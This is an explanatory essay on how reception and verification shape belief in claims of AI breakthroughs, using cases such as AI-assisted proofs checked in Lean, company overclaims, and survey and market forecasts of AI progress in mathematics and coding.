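# How public reception affects belief in claims of AI breakthroughs

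## What a capability claim is and how it can be checked

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at the AI company OpenAI, wrote that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The keeper of the problem list replied that GPT-5 had only found other people's published solutions, and the post came down within days (Nusca, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, 2025). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. A day later, outside checkers certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

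Weil and Alpöge each made a capability claim, which is a statement that an AI system can do a certain task now or will be able to by a certain date. Few people who hear such a claim can check it, so most judge it by who is speaking, what others call that person, and the claim's reception, meaning public endorsement, ridicule, dispute or silence. Verification is a check by someone other than the claimant, or by a program that others can run. Reception usually comes within hours. Verification took a day for the Riemann proof, but a 1998 proof about stacking spheres was not verified until 2014.

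### Four kinds of claim

A forecast that an AI system will do a task by 2030 is wrong if 2030 ends and no system has done it. This is easy to check only if the forecaster defined the task clearly in advance, since people could argue for years about whether a system had "solved an important open problem". A single outcome can't refute a forecast of 30%, so checking a forecaster who gives probabilities requires collecting many forecasts and seeing whether the events rated at 30% happen about three times in ten.

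A report of a result is a claim that a system has already done something, and an error in the work refutes it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three of them. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had broken a central argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs.

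A result can be correct even when a claim about what it means is wrong. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, open for more than thirty years, and a proof checker accepted the proof. But Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the Erdős problems, pointed out that the problem exists in two versions and that the model had solved the easier one. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, the mathematician Terence Tao traced the confusion to Erdős himself, who had left out an important hypothesis in two of three papers, so that the answer followed from a known theorem. Nobody found a mistake in the proof, but these findings weakened the suggestion that an AI had solved a hard problem. Many overclaims (claims that go beyond their evidence) are of this type, and people can detect them only by considering the earlier literature, the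 difficulty of the task, and the amount of human help.

People also dispute what a result means by playing down its importance. In 2026 Claude agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to do the same work, compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. He accepts the result but disputes its importance, which running the code again could not settle.

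A single success refutes a claim of limits, such as "AI cannot do this", but no number of failures proves it. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof-checking language Lean, recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that in April Buzzard laughed when someone asked whether AI would help with the Fermat project. Months later the work was done. People rarely date such claims, so it is often unclear whether they mean "today's systems cannot", which may become false within months, or "no system ever will".

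Mathematicians can occasionally prove a limit on what algorithms can do. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, and that this task is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem no computer program can solve. Their theorem covers all possible texts, so it leaves open how often a given system makes mistakes on the texts mathematicians actually write.

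### From the claimant's word to a computer-checked proof

The weakest support for a claim is the claimant's word. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies modern physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* quotes the physicists as wanting "to be convinced that it is correct" before it was released.

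A claim needs checking even when the person making it is eminent. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, announced a "simple proof" of the Riemann Hypothesis, as Mint's *Riemann* reported that week. He offered a five-page summary, but the mathematics site The Aperiodical soon concluded that it was not a proof, because the argument required a function with properties that, according to specialists, no function can have. 444's *Egy nagy túrót bizonyított a 89 éves lovag, nem a Riemann-sejtést* (2018) adds that the site's writers were sceptical from the start but gave Atiyah the benefit of the doubt, which they had not given an unknown claimant a few years earlier.

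A demonstration is better because outsiders can at least look at something, but the claimant chooses what to show and can leave out the failures. For example, anyone can read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, but outsiders have to trust its statement that its models worked for an average of three hours on each result, because they can't run the unreleased model.

A benchmark score comes from a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so the claimant cannot pick out the successes afterwards, and people can compare systems. Scores still mislead when the answers leaked into the training data or the scoring program has faults. If a company tests its own model and nobody else can repeat the run, the public has to take the company's word for the result.

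A test by an outside body removes that dependence, but it takes time and expertise. Buzzard went through thirty of the OpenAI manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant. Even expert referees may not reach certainty about a proof. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998 that they had proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees for the journal *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for four years and said they were 99% sure of it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that the debate continued and that Hales decided only a machine could settle it. He announced a project to check the proof by machine in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014.

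A proof that a computer has checked line by line is the strongest check on a claim, but it is available only for a narrow class of claims. Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable. The only way to check a forecast is to wait, and in the meantime the forecaster's record is the nearest substitute.

### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a mathematical proof so that a computer checks every step. Its large outer layer translates what the author wrote, including any shortcuts, into a very basic logical language. A small core, called the kernel, then rejects any step in the translated proof that does not follow from the rules. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can check whether the books balance without understanding the business. Similarly, the kernel's check does not depend on who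 wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

The kernel is software, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the usual protection, which is to run the proof through several kernels written in different languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

Authors can also cheat or leave gaps by using the command "sorry" to skip a proof or by adding their own axioms, which may be false. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks for these problems. A simple one lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones is a reason to look closer. The strictest is meant for proofs that may actively mislead, which the manual says include AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone first writes the theorem's statement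 in a separate, trusted file. The tool comparator then builds the proof in an isolated part of the machine, exports it, replays it through one or more kernels and confirms that the proved theorem matches the trusted file.

All of this establishes that the code proves the theorem as written. Lean's main gap is that it can't check whether that theorem is the intended problem, so people have to judge that. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though it is not the Riemann Hypothesis. Someone could even redefine the whole numbers so that some other statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

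The best safeguard against a wrong formal statement is to use one that other people wrote and examined beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, well over a year before Alpöge's proof. His checkers could therefore use a statement that he had not written himself. Anthropic reports that in the Fermat project, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, but the kernel does not check that this line expresses the theorem correctly.

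Readers can infer too much from the fact that a paper comes with Lean code if nobody has compared the theorem stated in the code with the one in the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social network Mathstodon, quotes a count by Buzzard that of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code attached, around 38 (about one in eight) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The overclaim arises only if a reader assumes that the attached code proves the paper's main theorem.

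Lean code can also pass without matching the written proof it accompanies. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, came with code that passed Lean's checks, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the code does not follow the proof in the paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem can therefore be right even if the paper's argument for it remains unchecked.

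Lean also can't check whether a result is new, whether it matters, or who found it. Even if Lean had accepted all ten solutions in Weil's post, his claim would still have been false, because the solutions were old. The communities' statement on the Riemann Hypothesis certifies a theorem and does not mention Claude. The public depends on Alpöge's account to know how much of the work the model did.

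Most people never run the check. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean but that "this is also basically an appeal to authority". He has a point. Anyone can repeat the check, which makes this authority much easier to test than a famous name, but nearly everyone only hears what other people concluded from it, and those reports are part of the claim's reception.

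### Three links between reception and belief

When people mock a claim and most people also disbelieve it, the mockery may have lowered belief because readers saw the jokes and dismissed the claim. The disbelief may also have come first and led to the jokes. Or the claim may have been visibly weak, which led to both, and belief would have been just as low if nobody had joked.

These links are hard to separate in real episodes. Bloom's reply to Weil's post contained evidence, namely that published solutions existed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied "This is embarrassing", which added no evidence. A reader who changed his mind after seeing both may not know which reply persuaded him.

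An experiment can test whether reactions change belief, which post counts and opinion polls cannot settle because all three links predict that ridicule and disbelief go together. Researchers show every participant the same claim with the same evidence and randomly assign whether mockery, praise or nothing appears beneath it. Because the assignment is random, any difference in average belief between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the reactions. If the researchers also randomly vary the strength of the evidence, the participants who see no reactions show how far the evidence alone moves belief.

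To test whether belief affects reception, researchers have to first record what participants privately think of AI, then show them all the same claim and evidence and let them comment. If the doubters mock the claim more, differences in evidence can't explain it. This design is weaker than a randomized experiment because doubt isn't randomly assigned, so doubters may also differ from other participants in knowledge or temperament.

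Outside the laboratory, researchers can survey the same people several times to see whether their beliefs changed before or after the reactions did. But evidence and reactions often appear together. For example, the Lean and Mathlib communities' statement both reported the results of the checks and congratulated Alpöge.

### Belief as a probability

To measure such effects one has to treat belief as a matter of degree. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, did so when he told *The New York Times* that he was 98 or 99% certain of Alpöge's proof. Once belief is a probability, Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 99% means 99 to 1. The rule is then:

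posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Someone in a windowless office thinks there is a 20% chance that it is raining, which is odds of 1 to 4. A colleague walks in with an umbrella. She carries one on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives posterior odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of rain. Another colleague carries an umbrella every day. His umbrella has a likelihood ratio of 1, so seeing it should not change the estimate. Similarly, a reaction from a commentator who mocks every AI announcement, or from one who applauds them all, should not change how likely a claim seems.

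A reader can reasonably take the prior odds from the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out true. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and that almost all are wrong. A reader might therefore have started at one chance in a thousand. To reach 99%, that reader must have treated the evidence as about 100,000 times more probable if the proof was right than if it was wrong. Atiyah's two prizes could not justify a ratio that large, though several independent kernels and a theorem statement that experts had vetted in advance plausibly could.

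## How forecasts of AI progress in mathematics and coding turned out

Measuring how often forecasts of AI progress come true requires forecasts collected before anyone knew the outcome, because people mostly remember the spectacular hits and misses. Researchers and forecasting platforms have collected such forecasts since 2016. In mathematics, groups of forecasters usually underestimated the pace of progress, while the boldest individuals usually overestimated it.

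### Machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2022

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015. About a fifth of those contacted replied, 352 in all. Each respondent gave dates or probabilities for a few of 32 milestones, two of which concerned mathematics. One was to do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for young mathematicians. The other was to come up with and prove theorems fit for top journals, with the proving done "routinely and autonomously".

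In the best-known summary of the forecasts, researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition in 2051 and to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 2066. Those years come from respondents who were asked when each milestone would have an even chance of being feasible. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) gives their median answers as 35 and 50 years. Only 31 people considered the theorem milestone, and some of them got a differently worded question, so 2066 may rest on about fifteen answers. When Grace and colleagues combined both wordings, the dates were about 2050 and 2059.

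Some researchers surveyed in 2016 were asked how likely a task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Their median answer for both mathematical milestones was 5% within ten years. Respondents who were asked to name years instead gave the theorem milestone a 10% chance within ten years. The typical researcher therefore gave it a 5% to 10% chance by 2026. That forecast shows strong doubt, but it is much less wrong than "not until 2066" suggests.

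By late 2026, AI systems had gone far beyond contest problems. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, in July 2025, and Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude sixteen months later. It would be very odd if such systems needed until 2051 to match the best Putnam entrants. The theorem milestone is harder to score because it requires a system to work alone, routinely, and on theorems of its own. Any top journal would want a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but Riemann posed the problem and Alpöge guided the work. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts come closer to "routinely", though the referees of top journals would still have to judge them. A strict scorer could leave this milestone open, but 2066 no longer makes sense as a central estimate.

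The same researchers did fairly well on the full list of milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander found in 2023 that six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six had come later or were overdue. Only one miss fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, games and robotics progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, while language, including programming, progressed faster. For example, they expected that by 2026 AI would write short Python programs for simple tasks such as sorting, but Alexander dates that milestone to 2021.

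The Brier score is a more formal way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gives the surveyed researchers a score of 0.21, which is slightly better. They would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive sooner by the same factor (0.29). The experts as a group therefore had no general tendency to disbelieve in AI in 2016, but they expected progress in mathematics far too late.

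Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. The median forecast for the Putnam was now 2027, 24 years earlier than in the 2016 survey, and the median for the theorems was 2037, 29 years earlier. But the researchers expected the typical milestone three years later than the 2016 group had.

Alexander scored this second survey in 2023 and found that nine milestones had come early and none had come late. None could have been late yet, because the earliest date the researchers had given was 2024. But they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had already reached some of these before the survey. For example, respondents expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2025, but Alexander dates this to 2021. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and, according to his judges, met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take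 between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded sensible instead of estimating a date. "About five years" suggests that a task is hard but not hopeless, no matter when someone says it. Answers from 2016 lend this some support. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans within 45 years, but gave the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 122 years, although the two questions are nearly the same. If Alexander is right, a published forecast may reflect much less of the researcher's knowledge than a reader would assume.

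### The MATH benchmark and the persuasion tournament

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores on two benchmarks. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from competitions for the best American high-school students. When it came out in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems, while computer science undergraduates solved between 40% and 90%. The superforecasters predicted about 13% for June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, they predicted 57% and the result was 68%.

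Planned Obsolescence adds that Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and that he thought most of his colleagues expected even less. One argument for expecting slow progress came from the people who built MATH, who had found that larger models did only slightly better than small ones and concluded that substantial progress would need new methods as well as larger models. Their conclusion was reasonable given their data, but it gave no reason to expect new methods to take long.

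Steinhardt adjusted quickly. In mid-2022 he published forecasts for the following summer, and the results fell fairly near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a few points short of the expert level of 89.8%. Within a few years forecasters had moved on to much harder tests.

A larger group made forecasts in 2022 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and the organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what later happened in AI:

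| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The experts gave Olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so that result favours the experts' view of AI by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. The ratios for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are about 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four probably came out high because language models in general improved faster than people expected, and anyone who missed that would miss all four. Together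 they are therefore stronger evidence than one result, but much weaker than four independent ones.

Although the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, both they and the experts overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend. Caution usually helps forecasters, since most dramatic events don't happen by the date in the question, but it made the superforecasters' AI forecasts less accurate.

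Both groups of forecasters also seem to have underestimated how much companies would spend. According to Planned Obsolescence, both thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million, while the newsletter's author expected a run of more than $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who expect little investment in AI will also expect slow progress, which may explain some of the errors on benchmarks.

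### Forecasts for 2025

Three years later a different crowd did much better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. The AI Digest, a website, had recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Many were early in a career in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their forecasts therefore show how well people who already believed in fast progress could predict it. The medians for five benchmarks were as follows:

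| Benchmark | Best score at the outset | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

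The second figures in two of the rows are the scores of o3, an OpenAI model. Its score on FrontierMath makes the forecast there a little less remarkable, since a rise from 24% to 40% is easier to foresee than a rise from 2%. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some forecasters probably based their forecasts on the older ones.

Forecasts were nearly exact for FrontierMath and RE-Bench but seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters had argued that companies trained their models specifically to do well on that test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch thinks these were good arguments and doesn't think the forecasters should change their views much. In Epoch's own runs, the models had together solved 87% of the problems, so the forecasters were in effect expecting a single model to solve as many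 as all of them combined.

Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench. Based on the reasons some of them gave, Epoch concludes that many had noted how hard the test was but had not extended the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they might bring unwelcome scrutiny. That second reason is about publicity, so a forecaster could hold it and still be right about what the models could do. The OSWorld forecast was also much too low. Epoch called it fairly close when it had the result at 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, nearly 13 points above the forecast.

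Even a group of believers in AI did not consistently overestimate its progress. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later.

Individuals who made bold public predictions for the same year did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* grades five predictions made in 2024 about 2025, and none came fully true. Elon Musk had said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that a system would prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Aidan McLau put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven when he made the prediction. The collection is a convenience sample, and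 its compiler admits that it is biased, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from it. It therefore can't show how often enthusiasts in general are right.

Other people were far more cautious about the same prize problems. In November 2024, 73 forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus answered a question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of the end of June 2025. They gave a probability of 1%, and no AI system had solved one by that date. The 1% forecast was much better than McLau's 60%, though it looks dismissive to an enthusiast and AI-assisted proofs did arrive the following year. It can be reasonable to doubt that a breakthrough will come by a particular date even when it is unreasonable to doubt that it will come within the decade.

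*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, is the best-known forecast of rapid progress in coding. It gave a rough median date of 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, later gave a set of median values that put an "automated coder" in May 2031. The two milestones may not be identical, and neither date has passed, so the forecasts can't yet be judged. But during 2025 at least one author was working with a date well after the one that made the scenario famous.

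### Forecasts of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis is an unusually clean test of forecasts because the problem is old, precise and famous, and people had singled it out long in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says it was the challenge people most often named beforehand as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Mowshowitz reports that the central Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement on November 20. The Metaculus page for isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, lists a still later forecast from November 2025, when the 21 people who had answered a question about all the remaining prize problems had a median of December 2059 for Riemann.

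Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus forecasters enter a number and don't come back to it, so the displayed forecast lags behind what an attentive person would have said. He thinks the real expectation was somewhat sooner than 2035 but nowhere near 2026. If the questions are comparable, forecasters moved the date more than twenty years earlier within a single year, and it was still nine years too late.

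These medians also don't show how likely forecasters thought an early proof was. On a related Metaculus question about any of the prize problems, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median in June 2026 was December 2035, but the 17 forecasters together gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. Someone who saw only the median would have thought them much more dismissive of an early solution than they were.

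Manifold's play-money market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* directly addresses an AI proof of Riemann. In February 2026, its prices implied a 3% chance that an AI model would solve it alone and a 20% chance that a human and an AI would solve it together, the case Alpöge describes. This suggests far more belief in such a proof than the dates on Metaculus do, but only sixteen people had traded, with almost nothing at stake, so one or two of them could have set the price.

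Forecasters found it easier to believe that a person or an AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In January 2025, 182 people gave a 58% chance on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which counted solutions by either humans or AI. That July, traders gave 31% on Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*. In November, 230 forecasters on isinlor's question gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next one. Forecasters were more doubtful about shorter deadlines. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 29% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2026. None of these probabilities is absurd in hindsight. The forecasters' larger mistake was expecting the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved for seven years longer than Yang–Mills.

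Some of the low forecasts reflect prize rules as well as doubts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel that estimated the chance of AI solving one of the Clay Institute's prize problems, or substantially helping to, by 2030. The median estimate was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. But a problem counted as solved only if the Clay Institute recognised the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster of the title, therefore gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. Someone certain that a proof would exist by the end of 2026 could have given the same forecasts.

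His forecast for 2027 will almost certainly score as a success, although the proof came a year before the deadline. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no traditional paper, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. It therefore isn't clear when the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year waiting period for the prize begins. In December 2026 the institute had still not decided whether to award the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The "20% by 2030" figure does not represent the experts' view of what AI can do.

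### Benchmark scores and useful work

People who write forecasting questions look for uncertain outcomes, so their AI questions have often covered benchmarks on which models were already improving. They write few questions about tests on which every model has scored zero for years. Forecasters who tend to predict little change will therefore look less accurate on these questions than they would on a random sample of tasks. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues partly corrects for this because it also included folding laundry, assembling Lego and running a five-kilometre race against humans. On that broader list, respondents overestimated progress as often as they underestimated it. The finding that people underestimate AI is well supported for mathematics and language, but much less so for physical tasks.

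A benchmark score can also rise without a matching rise in what people can do with the system. Epoch points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. A correct forecast of the score is therefore weak evidence of whether AI can take over the research. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades, while Lifland expects it much sooner. According to Epoch, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks mean. More benchmark results would not settle that disagreement. Similarly, in the persuasion tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to their views on long-run catastrophe.

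Revenue is closer to a measure of usefulness, though customers can pay for tools that disappoint them. The 2025 forecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of December, but it reached $30.4 billion. They had started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct one, about $6.4 billion. But even if they had tripled the correct figure, which was at the high end of the growth they considered, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public attention, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

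## Ridicule of early forecasts and what it is evidence of

Some people who forecast rapid AI progress were ridiculed and later turned out to be right. The best-known cases give less reason to believe the next ridiculed forecast than the usual retellings suggest, although the forecasters' supporters sometimes cite this history as a reason to believe it. Critics often gave reasons, some of the forecasts missed their dates, and AI researchers ridiculed a sceptic who was right about the deadlines.

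### Marcus and the OpenAI post of September 2024

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that worked through many intermediate steps before answering. Noam Brown, who helped build it, wrote that o1 spent only seconds on a problem and that OpenAI wanted later versions to spend "hours, days, even weeks". He then asked what readers would pay for a new cancer drug, for breakthrough batteries or "for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis". He stated an aim and hinted at what might follow, but gave no date or probability. That is a much weaker claim about AI's capabilities than a forecast that it would prove the hypothesis by 2026.

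Tangermann quotes at length a reply from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of large language models, in *OpenAI’s New “Strawberry” AI Is Still Making Idiotic Mistakes*. Marcus said he liked much of Brown's work but complained that the post "invites the inference" that versions of o1 might deliver all three results if they ran for weeks or months, which he called "not realistic". He argued that the drug and the batteries would still require clinical and laboratory work. For the Riemann Hypothesis, he pointed to o1's unreliability. Brown had admitted that the model still made mistakes at tic-tac-toe, and Marcus thought longer processing "unlikely to reach transcendent reasoning".

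Two days after Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalled in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that Marcus had "chastised" an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting such an ambition. The word "misleading" doesn't occur in the passages that Tangermann quotes, so it may come from another post. "Chastised" is fair, but Häggström leaves out the compliment and the reasons in Marcus's reply, which was a reasoned rebuke without mockery.

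Marcus's argument about the Riemann hypothesis turned out badly. Brown had written about future versions, and the mistakes one company's model made at tic-tac-toe in 2024 were very weak evidence of what another company's model could help prove 26 months later. Taken literally, Marcus may still be right, since nobody has shown that o1 could have proved the hypothesis in any amount of time. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, runs from October 6 to November 16, 2026, just under six weeks. This is close to Brown's "weeks", although it doesn't show how long the model itself was running.

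Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and added that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. He may also be right about that, but it doesn't justify the 2024 reply, because Brown had never said that the model would work alone.

Many people who knew more mathematics than Marcus shared his doubts. In July 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not". In the same comment, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, he pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He also allowed that some or all of the obstacles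 might be overcome soon. Litt's statement holds up better than Marcus's, because the proof could arrive within sixteen months without having been clearly on the horizon. According to Häggström, Terence Tao was still suggesting 2050 about a month before the proof. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Brown himself wrote "We still haven’t solved math" in August 2026.

Skeptics also received abuse. In the week of o1's release, Marcus posted his usual warning that language models are not general intelligence, and complained that "fan boys" had called him a hater for it.

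### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke about programming at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in the United States. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that "we are not far from the world" where AI writes 90% of the code, and "I think we’ll be there in three to six months". He was less definite about AI writing essentially all of the code, saying that we "may" be in that world in twelve months. He expected people to continue deciding what a program should do and how to design it. The three-to-six-month period ended on September 10, 2025.

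He never said whose code he meant. The words "what we are finding" just before the forecast may refer to Anthropic's own experience, but a listener could easily take the forecast to cover code written everywhere. Fortune (2025) reported it that week as 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast, stating that AI would be writing all code.

One prominent critic, IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna, countered the same week that he expected AI to write 20% to 30% of code. Once the six months were up, others treated the forecast as plainly refuted. Amodei complained that September that people thought it had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. In a later interview he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether that meant 90% of all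 code at Anthropic, he said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

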